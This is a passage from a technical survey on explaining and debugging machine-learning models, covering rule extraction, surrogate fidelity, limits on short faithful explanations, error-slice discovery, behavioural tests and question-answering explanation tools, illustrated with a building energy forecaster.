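Their method starts from a large pool of candidate conditions and searches for the rule set R with the best weighted score:

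maximise λ1·f1(R) + λ2·f2(R) + λ3·f3(R) + λ4·f4(R) + λ5·f5(R)

The first term rewards using few conditions, and the second rewards using different inputs in the outer conditions and the inner rules. The third rewards having few records that match more than one rule, the fourth rewards covering many records, and the fifth rewards agreeing with the model. The user also limits the number of rules, conditions per rule, and groups. Finding the best set is too slow in general, so the method uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the best possible score.

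The same model can have a short, rough explanation or a long, faithful one, depending on the weights and limits someone chooses. A user can also choose which inputs appear in the outer conditions. In the researchers' example, a doctor wants to see how a model of depression behaves for patients with different exercise and smoking habits. A maintainer could choose an input that is drifting, such as temperature, and see how the model behaves in each part of that input's range.

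The disagreement term counts only records that at least one rule covers, so a rule set could score perfectly on it by skipping every difficult record. The method therefore needs a separate reward for coverage. Records that no rule covers receive a default label, and an engineer should check how many there are.

### Merging local rules into global ones

A model may be too irregular for one small tree to imitate, yet behave simply in the neighbourhood of any single input. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, build on this assumption. They begin with many local rules, each explaining one output, such as "if the applicant is unemployed, at least 25 and asking for at most 10,000, refuse the loan". Their algorithm then combines them:

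1. Treat each local rule as a rule set of its own.
2. Measure how similar each pair of sets is, by dividing the number of records that both cover by the number that either covers. If one covers 60 records, another covers 50, and 40 of these are the same, the similarity is 40/70, or 0.57.
3. Merge the most similar pair. Keep the result if it does at least as well on a score that rewards accuracy and penalises length, and otherwise try the next pair.
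4. Repeat until no merge helps, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Setzu and colleagues also tested the method with few local rules, and with no data for building the global explanation. This could help a team whose supplier shares explanations of a model but not the data behind it.

The merged rules can only be as good as the local ones, and local methods often give different explanations of the same output, a problem noted in *CFIRE* (2025). Its algorithm looks for combinations of inputs that recur across many local explanations, and writes rules using only those inputs. GLocalX's last step, which discards low-fidelity rules, makes the explanation tidier but could remove a maintainer's only rule about a region where the model behaves oddly.

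### How 95% fidelity can hide a fault

For a model f that sorts inputs into classes and a surrogate g, fidelity on N test inputs is

fidelity = (1/N) × (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x))

For numerical outputs, researchers often use the average squared difference between g and f instead. Both measures compare g with the model rather than with the correct outputs, so a faithful surrogate has to copy the model's mistakes.

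Suppose an engineer sorts the building model's forecasts into "high" and "normal", extracts a tree, and tests it on 10,000 hours. The tree disagrees with the model on 500 of them, so its fidelity is 95%. The model wrongly forecasts high demand on hot evenings when the building is nearly empty, and the tree outputs "normal" for all 200 of those hours.

| Part of the tree | Hours | Disagreements | Fidelity | Reach × (1 − fidelity) |
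|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf for evenings with few people | 500 | 200 | 60% | 0.020 |
| Leaf for busy daytime hours | 4,000 | 240 | 94% | 0.024 |
| All other leaves together | 5,500 | 60 | 98.9% | 0.006 |
| Whole tree | 10,000 | 500 | 95% | 0.050 |

The tree gives the correct answer for the 200 faulty hours, so an engineer who reads it sees no sign of the model's fault. If the tree has room for one more question, TREPAN will use it to split the daytime leaf, where there are more disagreements to remove. That is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it doesn't help engineers find faults. Undetected faults tend to be in small regions, because ordinary accuracy tests reveal the ones in large regions.

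High fidelity can also mean very little when one output is much more common than the others. If the model forecasts "normal" for 93% of hours, a surrogate that always outputs "normal" has a fidelity of 93%. Even with high fidelity on past data, a surrogate may rely on a different input that is correlated with the one the model uses, as Rudin warns.

Engineers can reduce these risks by checking the surrogate's fidelity in each leaf and examining the cases where it disagrees with the model. They don't need meter readings, because they can run both the model and the surrogate. In the example, 200 of the 500 disagreements fall on hot evenings with few people in the building, which would help engineers see where the surrogate departs from the model.

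Another check is to compare the stand-in's answers with the model's on questions the engineer has. Bastani and colleagues did this for four questions about the diabetes forest, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk for a certain group. Their tree's answers matched the forest's behaviour on all four, and a rule list's matched on three. Four questions are too few to show which method is better, but this kind of test is closer to a maintainer's needs than an average over all inputs.

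### Why a complete account can't always be short

Better extraction methods can raise fidelity, but there is a limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They use shortness to stand in for interpretability, because people can't read or remember an extremely long text. Their main inequality is

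E[−log q(Y | X)] + E[L·|e_X| + 2 log(L·|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

E means the average over the inputs X and correct outputs Y that occur in the environment. With base-2 logarithms, the quantities are in bits.

- q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to output y for input x. Its perplexity is 1/q(y | x). An AI that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and the logarithm of that is 3 bits. Lower is better.
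- e_x is a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on input x. This means that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. |e_x| is its length in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes, which is 7 for basic English text.
- C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.
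- c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The AI's average log perplexity plus the length of its explanation must be at least the complexity of the correct outputs, apart from small corrections.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Each possible output gets a segment of a line of length 1, as wide as the output's probability. A binary fraction that falls inside a segment identifies its output. Writing the fraction for y takes roughly −log q(y | x) digits, so wider segments need fewer. Anyone with the explanation can reconstruct the segments and decode the fraction. The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoder therefore form a program that produces y from x. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest such program, so this one can't be shorter than that. The extra logarithm in the inequality accounts for the bits that mark where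 the explanation ends.

Suppose a system writes long reports, the correct report has an average complexity of a million bits, and the system's average log perplexity is 200,000 bits. If the constant is small, a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on one input must average about 800,000 bits. That is about 114,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words. A global explanation must be at least as long as any of the local ones, up to a constant.

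A model's code and parameters are always a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even at reduced precision. A person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take about 14 years.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is weakest for models like the building forecaster. A program can always produce an output by containing it, so C(y | x) is never more than the length of the output plus a constant. A whole number of kilowatts below 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation of a single forecast. It is a meaningful constraint only if we treat a large batch of hours as one input. Two years of forecasts would take 175,200 bits, or about 25,000 characters, and the true minimum is probably much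 lower because demand follows from the hour, the weather and the number of people.

A short, complete explanation of the building model may still not exist. The inequality depends on how complex the environment is, whereas a complete explanation must also cover every quirk the model picked up in training. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so nobody can work out the minimum length for a particular system. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the theorem to matter, because programs did them badly before large language models arrived.

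An AI can have a short explanation even when its environment is complicated. Suzuki and Wang construct cases in which a full description of the environment is arbitrarily longer than the explanation of an AI that performs almost perfectly, because the environment's complexity lies in details that barely affect average performance. Their theorem therefore uses the complexity of individual outputs rather than that of the environment.

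Maintainers may also not need a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation can be easy if it is repetitive, and reply that a repetitive text has a short equivalent. But programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full, by looking up the part they need. A long, well-indexed account of a model could be useful in the same way, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

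Complete faithfulness is also a very high standard, because an explanation fails it by getting one probability slightly wrong for one input. Suzuki and Wang leave open how long a nearly faithful explanation must be, and they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. This suits tasks a maintainer can define in advance, such as checking how the forecast responds to a drifting temperature. It helps less with unknown faults, because the engineer doesn't yet know which part matters.

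The theorem also covers a model's internal states if we count them as part of its output. Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. However, that decision concerns the networks' internals, not their input-output behaviour.

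### What the theorem implies for the five views

Each of the five ways to explain a model has to give something up when the environment is complex:

- A directly readable model is a completely faithful explanation of itself, so it must either grow long or perform less well. The hospital readmission model, with its more than 4,000 functions, grew long.
- Effect curves stay short by averaging, so they give up complete faithfulness. The engineer has to check whether the average hides anything relevant to the task.
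- A short surrogate also gives up complete faithfulness, unless the team deploys it in place of the original model. It is then a readable model, as Rudin recommends, and the team accepts any loss of accuracy.
- A report of the inputs on which a model fails doesn't attempt to describe the whole function. The theorem therefore hardly affects it, but such a report can't replace a description of how the outputs change.
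- A description in words is subject to the same limit as any other text, so a fluent one-page summary of a complex system must leave something out. A tool that answers questions can keep each answer short while the full set of possible answers remains very long.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A partial explanation can also fail at the task an engineer chose it for. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for complete and linear attribution methods, which include SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs. If the model can take a rich enough variety of shapes, an engineer who uses such attributions to infer how it behaves near an input may do no better than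 random guessing.

A model with temperature as its only input shows why. Its SHAP value is the forecast minus the average forecast. Suppose two versions both average 300 kilowatts and both forecast 330 at 30 degrees, so the attribution is +30 in each. In one version the forecast is still rising at 30 degrees, while in the other it peaked at 28 and is falling. An engineer can't tell from the attribution whether one more degree would raise or lower the forecast, but can find out by running each version at 31 degrees. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that, for a precisely defined task, running the model repeatedly can work better than using attributions.

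Suzuki and Wang point out that this result applies to attributions, not to explanations in general. Plotting the attributions for many temperatures would also distinguish the two versions, because with a single input the plot is the forecast curve shifted down by 300 kilowatts. With several inputs, the plots might not distinguish them, as the SHAP values for the two toy sensors showed.

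## The case for reporting the groups of inputs on which a model fails

A surrogate that matches the building model on 95% of hours can still fail to reveal the 200 hours on which the model wrongly forecasts high demand. An engineer who has the meter readings can look for those hours directly and list the slices where the model fails, such as evenings with few people in the building, when the average error triples.

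Supporters of this approach argue that a maintainer can act more readily on a sentence describing a group of inputs where the model fails than on a description of the whole function. From that sentence, the engineer can learn which forecasts to distrust tonight and where to collect more data or add a hand-written rule. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) also mentions the last two uses. Data scientists interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted a list of such groups, or slices, and Suzuki and Wang's limit on short explanations hardly affects such a list.

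### Searching a table for weak slices

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, a tool for data in tables. Its main search works as follows:

1. Divide each numerical input into ranges, so that every candidate condition looks like "temperature from 30 to 35" or "day is Sunday".
2. For each slice with one condition, compare the model's average loss (a measure of error) inside the slice with its average loss on all other records.
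3. Report the slice if the difference is large compared with the spread of the losses, and if a statistical test suggests that chance would rarely produce it.
4. Add a second condition to the slices that did not qualify and test again. Continue with more conditions until the list is as long as the user asked for.

For a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the largest group on which the model performed poorly was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records. Chung and colleagues also trained a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its successes. The tree can't produce overlapping groups, and one of its top five results needed four conditions to describe a group of seven people.

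Slice Finder never adds conditions to a slice that already qualifies. This keeps the descriptions short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm object that it can hide the slices with the largest errors. If "evening" qualifies, the tool will not go on to "hot evenings with few people", where the errors may be much worse. Their own tool, SliceLine, gives each slice a score and finds the slices with the highest scores:

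score = α × (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error over all records, n is the number of records, and |S| is the number in the slice. The first part rewards a high error and the second penalises a small slice. The user chooses the weight α.

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 hours of forecasts and meter readings, with an average error of 12 kilowatts. On the 500 evening hours with few people in the building, the average error is 36. With α = 0.95, the value used in most of the SliceLine experiments, the score is

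0.95 × (36/12 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000/500 − 1) = 1.90 − 0.95 = 0.95

| Slice | Hours | Average error (kW) | Share of total error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 10,000 | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| Evenings | 2,500 | 18 | 37.5% | 0.325 |
| Evenings, few people | 500 | 36 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Evenings, few people, hot | 200 | 60 | 10% | 1.35 |
| Evenings, few people, hot, public holiday | 40 | 96 | 3.2% | −5.8 |

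SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero and have enough records. The default minimum is 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so here it is 100 hours. The holiday slice has the worst errors in the table, but SliceLine does not report it because it does not score above zero and has fewer than 100 hours.

At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balancing error against size, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more than the model's total error. At α = 0.95, even a very small slice must contain more than 5.3% of the total error (0.05/0.95) to score above zero. An engineer who worries about rare but severe failures should raise α and lower the minimum slice size. With α = 0.99, the holiday slice would score 4.44.

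SliceLine can cover every combination of conditions because it rules out most of them without checking each one. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove records, so the slice's size and total error never increase. If a group of 80 holiday evenings is too small to consider, so is every slice within it, and the program skips them all. It also skips a group when no slice inside it could beat the best ones found so far. In one dataset with 192 million records and 76 million possible conditions, only 209 conditions covered enough records. The search for slices with up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. On some datasets with strongly correlated inputs, the researchers had to stop at three or four conditions.

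Sliceline, an open-source Python package, searches for groups of inputs on which a model fails, using only the table of inputs and the list of errors. The same search works on images if someone has recorded facts about them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses conditions such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden.

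### Slices that look bad by chance

A model tested on many groups of records will do badly on some by chance. Suppose a model has 20 inputs, each with five possible values or ranges. That gives 100 slices with one condition and, from 190 pairs of inputs with 25 combinations each, 4,750 slices with two. An engineer who tested all 4,850 at the usual 5% level would flag about 240 on average, even if no slice truly differed from the rest. Three-condition slices would add about 7,100 more false alarms. Because slices overlap, false alarms tend to come in clusters, so the actual number could be far from the average.

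The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A slice would then need a p-value below about 0.00001, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no different. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real problems.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than q × rank / number of tests. The engineer reports the slice with that p-value and every slice with a smaller one. With q = 0.10, the tenth smallest p-value would meet the condition if it were at most 0.0002. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings in the report at or below 10%.

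Both methods require the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a weak slice. Alpha-investing suits engineers who keep changing the search and don't know how many tests they will run.

Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine because it sets a minimum slice size and gives people a short list to inspect. But slices that have high error by chance tend to rise to the top of a long ranking, and inspection may not catch them, because an engineer can usually think of a reason why any slice might be difficult.

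In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model got 51% of 115 questions about long documents wrong, and SliceLine found a group of these questions that it got wrong 93% of the time. They then tested 41 single properties of the questions, such as length and subject, and none passed their check for chance. In a separate analysis, they searched one part of the data and checked the results on the rest. Questions with a high density of named entities had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the first part, but only 5 points lower in the rest.

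This doesn't prove that SliceLine's group was a fluke, because Repantis and colleagues did not test that combination of properties. Their audit was also too small to find moderate problems. In simulations of the same size, their method confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points only 1.5% of the time, and it reached a success rate of about 80% only when the difference was 46 or 47 points, so an engineer learns very little from finding no confirmed slices in 115 records.

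The check did work on a strong pattern. In 160 questions about linked tables, the model was wrong on 65% of those that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5% of those that needed one. The researchers' method, JANUS, compares real properties with "decoys", the same properties shuffled at random among the records. It confirmed six patterns, five of them related to the long lookups, and the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.10 confirmed the same six. In simulations of the long-document audit with no real patterns, JANUS reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Both figures include a final check on separate data, which greatly reduced false reports. Benjamini–Hochberg followed by such a check therefore looks like the better choice.

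Neighbouring hours in one building's records also resemble each other. The 200 hot evening hours might come from just two heatwaves, and tests that treat each hour as independent would then greatly overstate the evidence. The engineer should check the slice on a different summer rather than on hours picked at random from the same one.

### Finding slices in images and text

A table search needs columns, and images often have none for the thing that matters. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss patients who don't yet have a drain, and the hospital's data may not record who has one. Domino searches for such groups in three steps:

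1. Turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model trained on images and their captions. An image and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.
2. Group images that have similar embeddings and on which the model made the same kind of mistake. A setting controls how much the mistakes count compared with the similarity.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and choose the phrase that fits the remainder best.

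To measure how well this works, the researchers created 1,235 test cases with known weak groups by making one kind of image rare in the training data, giving it wrong labels, or linking it to a misleading clue. Domino recovered the weak group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase correctly named 35% to 41% of groups, depending on the type of weakness. That is useful for suggesting problems, but a maintainer can't take an empty result to mean that the model has no weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give practitioners a false sense of security.

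Later methods often begin with descriptions. *HiBug2* (2025) tags the images and lists every combination of tags shared by enough images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate descriptions of situations in which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each part of an image fits each description. The method keeps a description if the detector errs more often as the fit improves.

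*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a network's errors by the concepts behind them. The network first predicts readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from them.

The table compares both new methods with Domino on planted or known weaknesses. It reports precision at 10, which is the share of true weak-group members among the ten images that a method places most firmly in a slice.

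| Dataset | Tested by | Domino | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | Konforti and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | Zhang and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces (CelebA), predicting sex | Konforti and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Faces (CelebA), predicting blonde hair | Zhang and colleagues | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors (MetaShift) | Konforti and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.91 |
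| Objects in unusual settings (NICO++), strongest misleading pattern | Zhang and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The new methods do at least as well in every row. But Domino scores 1.00 in one test on Waterbirds and 0.62 in the other, so the set-up can matter more than the choice of method. This table is not a sound basis for comparing the two new methods with each other.

Zhang and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from real mistakes made by object detectors. Their method scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It produced 102 slices, 74% of which matched a known weakness, while 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 slices did. However, the researchers had replaced every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer. A deployed model also makes scattered mistakes outside its weak slices, which would make those slices harder to find.

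The best evidence that a slice can guide a repair comes from the same work. Further training on all images with bicycles raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images in the slice of partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6. No engineer had to interpret the slice, so the result supports using slices to target retraining but is little evidence of how well people use such reports.

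### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test starts from something the model ought to do, rather than from recorded errors as slice search does. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) organised such tests for language software into a method called CheckList, with three types of test. The table gives an example of each type for a model that labels airline reviews as positive or negative, and one for the building model.

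| Type | What it checks | Airline reviews | Building forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with a known answer | "I didn't enjoy the flight" is negative | An empty building on a mild night needs less than 100 kW |
| Invariance | A change that should make no difference | Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" leaves the label the same | Raising sensor B alone by 10 degrees moves the forecast by less than 5 kW |
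| Directional expectation | A change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other | Adding "Never again" does not make the review more positive | Raising both sensors from 25 to 30 degrees at two in the afternoon does not lower the forecast |

Versions P, Q and R of the building model all pass the directional test, but only P, which ignores sensor B, passes the invariance test. P would fail the same test on sensor A, because a 10-degree error in that sensor moves its forecast by 40 kilowatts.

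CheckList also encourages engineers to list the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and to write tests of each type for every ability. Templates make this faster. For example, the template "I didn't {verb} the {thing}" gives 200 tests when filled with 10 verbs and 20 nouns.

Language models can also suggest the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a tool, AdaTest. The user gives a few examples, a language model writes similar ones, and AdaTest runs them on the model under test. The user keeps the valid tests that reveal failures, and the language model uses these to write more. *FailureAtlas* (2025) generates its own prompts to explore where image generators fail, because a fixed dataset covers some situations poorly and makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure.

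Someone still has to decide what the right output is. A language model might write a test requiring that demand always rises with temperature, which would be wrong for a building with electric heating. If nobody caught the error, the engineer might try to fix a model that was working correctly.

### Where a model fails, and why

A slice shows where a model fails but not why. The errors on hot evenings with few people could arise because such evenings are rare in the training data, because the occupancy counter resets at six o'clock, or because the cleaners run the air conditioning. Each cause needs a different remedy. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) makes a related distinction, classing CheckList as work that reveals bugs but doesn't fix them.

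Konforti and colleagues offer the most direct reply. In one of their slices, the network mistook land birds photographed on water for water birds. It had also wrongly predicted that these birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone probably doesn't explain the mistakes, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

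In other slices, the network predicted every important concept correctly and still gave the wrong label. This usually happened when the combination of concepts was rare in the training data, such as blonde men without a big nose, who made up about 1.5% of the men. An engineer would respond by collecting more examples of that combination, whereas a wrongly predicted concept suggests a problem with how the network processes the image.

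These explanations require a specific kind of network and training images labelled with concepts. A team that deploys an ordinary network could train a second one for diagnosis, but the two might fail for different reasons, which is also Rudin's objection to surrogates.

The engineer can also apply other explanation methods to the slice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the false alarms for one class. This is more detailed than an account of the whole model and takes less work than explaining every output separately. In 2021, they knew of no study that had used this approach to debug language software. For the building, the engineer could draw the individual curves for the 200 hours in the slice and see whether the forecast responds strangely to occupancy.

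### Missing labels and missing cases

Slice search needs correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. The building's meter supplies them every hour, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Behavioural tests partly avoid this problem, since invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model and need no recorded answers.

An engineer who is replacing a model can also compare the old and new versions. Chung and colleagues suggest searching for slices where the new version has a higher loss, which again requires correct answers. But Slice Finder accepts any score, so the engineer could instead search for slices where the two versions' outputs differ most. This would show where the update changes behaviour, but not which version is right.

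Text and image data may also lack labels showing which slices each record belongs to. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lets an engineer define a slice in words and uses a language model to find the records that belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a slice, then uses the answers to work out which other records do. Both reduce the work of labelling slices, but neither supplies correct answers for records that lack them.

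Failures that nobody has recorded or imagined are harder to deal with. Slice search can find a combination that no engineer would have suggested, but only if it occurs often enough in the data. If sensor B has never stuck, no slice will show what happens when it does. A behavioural test can create that situation, but only if someone thinks of it first. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also points out this limit.

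Language models can partly help with this. In the object detection benchmark, suggestions from a language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 alone, patterns drawn from the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73, so each found some weaknesses that the other missed. Zhang and colleagues accept that automatically generated suggestions may still be incomplete and expect that people will need to add their own. For the building, the most useful suggestions might come from the technician who knows which sensor is in the afternoon sun.

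## The case for describing behaviour in words and answering questions

An engineer who learns that the building model fails on hot evenings with few people will have more questions. Does the error depend on the number of people or on the temperature? Is it as bad on Sundays? Would it disappear if sensor B read two degrees lower? A fixed list of slices or a page of curves covers only the questions its designer anticipated. With a tool that takes questions in plain language, the engineer could ask these and follow up on each answer.

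Some evidence suggests that people want this. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 regular users of explanation tools (14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers). Twenty-four wanted some form of dialogue and brought it up unprompted. The same number disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was, and 21 disliked the lack of explanations for subgroups. All 26 had used LIME and SHAP, but only 11 said they understood LIME's technical details, and none understood how any other method worked. This may be why 17 wanted the system to choose the method for them.

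These were users of explanations in medicine and policy, not mainly maintainers, and wanting a tool doesn't show that it would help. Still, Hong and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who similarly wanted to explore how a model would behave in different scenarios.

### Turning a question into a calculation

Several of the same researchers went on to build TalkToModel, which answers questions about models that classify records in a table. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it works:

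1. The software sets up a small formal language from the names of the model's inputs and about two dozen operations. These include selecting records, changing an input, running the model, ranking the inputs and looking for patterns in the errors.
2. It fills in templates to produce 20,000 to 40,000 example questions, each with its translation into this language, and trains a language model on them.
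3. When a user types a question, the language model translates it. The software rules out any translation that breaks the grammar of the formal language.
4. The software runs the operations on the data and the model, and puts the results into prewritten sentences.

With a similar tool for the building model, the engineer could ask what the evening forecasts would be if both sensors read three degrees higher. The tool would translate the question into instructions to select the hours after six, add 3 to both readings and run the model. If the engineer then asked "And on Sundays?", the tool would repeat these steps with one more condition. In the researchers' example, a model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of patients over 30, and for 69.9% of them if their body mass index rises by 10.

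The software produces an answer like this by running the model on altered records, without using a separate explanation method. The altered records can contain combinations of values that never occurred, as with partial dependence, but here the engineer chooses the alterations and can change both sensor readings together.

Answering questions about why the model gave an output requires an explanation method. TalkToModel computes attributions with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then makes small random changes to the inputs that each ranks highest. It normally reports the attributions for which these changes affect the output most.

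Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts. The participants were 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each answered ten questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool.

| Group | Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers | Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
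| Machine learning group | Questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group | Correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The machine learning group answered about 94% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel, down from 159 with the dashboard.

These are large differences, but the questions were lookups with a single correct answer, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer. The study shows that people find facts faster by asking for them, but it provides little evidence about diagnosing a fault. Only 7 of the 13 in the machine learning group said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. One of them wrote,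 "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

Translation is a weak point. When crowd workers reworded the researchers' questions, the best language model translated 64–77% of them exactly right, depending on the dataset. That share fell to 24–51% for questions that combined operations in ways not found in the training examples. An engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault will probably ask more questions of that kind than a doctor checking a prediction.

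### Querying a store of explanations

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers, for which a faithful global explanation may contain thousands of rules. It treats the explanation as a database to search instead of a document to read.

The method starts with a local explanation of each image, which lists a small set of objects that is enough for the classifier to give its label. A bed and a wall might be enough for "bedroom". These lists are stored in a database. When a user asks what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, a language model picks one of 24 query templates and fills in the names. The software checks and runs the query, another small language model puts the result into a sentence, and the interface shows example images with the relevant objects marked.

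One answer in the paper is that sculptures in living rooms appear most often with walls (80%) and sofas (60%). The interface also gives the counts, 12 and 9, so the user can work out that the percentages come from only 15 images.

The table shows how often queries written by Gemma 2 9B, one of several language models tested, returned the correct result.

| Test questions | Number | Correct result |
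|---|---|---|
| New questions of the types used in training | 500 | 95.2% |
| Questions with spelling errors | 275 | 79.6% |
| Questions about a dataset with different objects | 500 | 89.6% |
| Familiar types of question in unfamiliar wording | 182 | 45.1% |
| Questions that need a new kind of query | 118 | 19.5% |

The language model clearly improves on a program of handwritten rules, which got 74.4% on the first test. However, the model got only 49% on one familiar type of question, about combinations of several objects, and a maintainer looking for interactions would need answers to those questions.

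The model got 35% of the 300 questions in the table's last two rows right, yet 99.3% of its queries ran without an error. When a question doesn't fit any template, the model tends to run the closest one. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but it means the engineer can receive a fluent answer to a question they didn't ask. TalkToModel partly guards against this by restating the question in each reply, with phrases such as "on data with age greater than 30", so a user may notice a misreading.

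All these percentages come from comparing a query's result with that of the correct query on the same database, so they would be just as high if every explanation in the database were wrong.

### Writing a description by experiment

An engineer may have no stored explanations and no training data, only a supplier's model that returns probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe what an image classifier responds to in this situation. To describe a class such as "snorkel", their method works as follows:

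1. Start with the phrase "a picture of a random object" and have an image generator draw it.
2. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability it gives to "snorkel".
3. Compare this with a running average of the earlier probabilities, to see whether the phrase is getting better, and with a target, to see how far it has to go.
4. Have one language model suggest changes to the phrase, which are drastic if the probability is far below the target and small if it is close. A second language model rewrites the phrase.
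5. Repeat until the classifier recognises a snorkel in ten pictures in a row, for at most 1,000 rounds. Test the words from the best phrases one at a time, and return the five that produce the highest probabilities.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar these words were to the true class names, on a scale where random words score 0.03. UNBOX scored 0.64 on one classifier and 0.49 on another. CLIPDissect, which needs the classifier's parameters and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27.

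Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't always mean a better description. The first classifier's snorkel class often responded to water, waves and sea animals instead of the snorkel, so an accurate description of it would score lower than the word "snorkel".

A repair experiment gives better evidence. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the researchers used the words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the groups where it did worst. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.6%, from 62.6% after ordinary training. Retraining with the true groups gave 89.9%.

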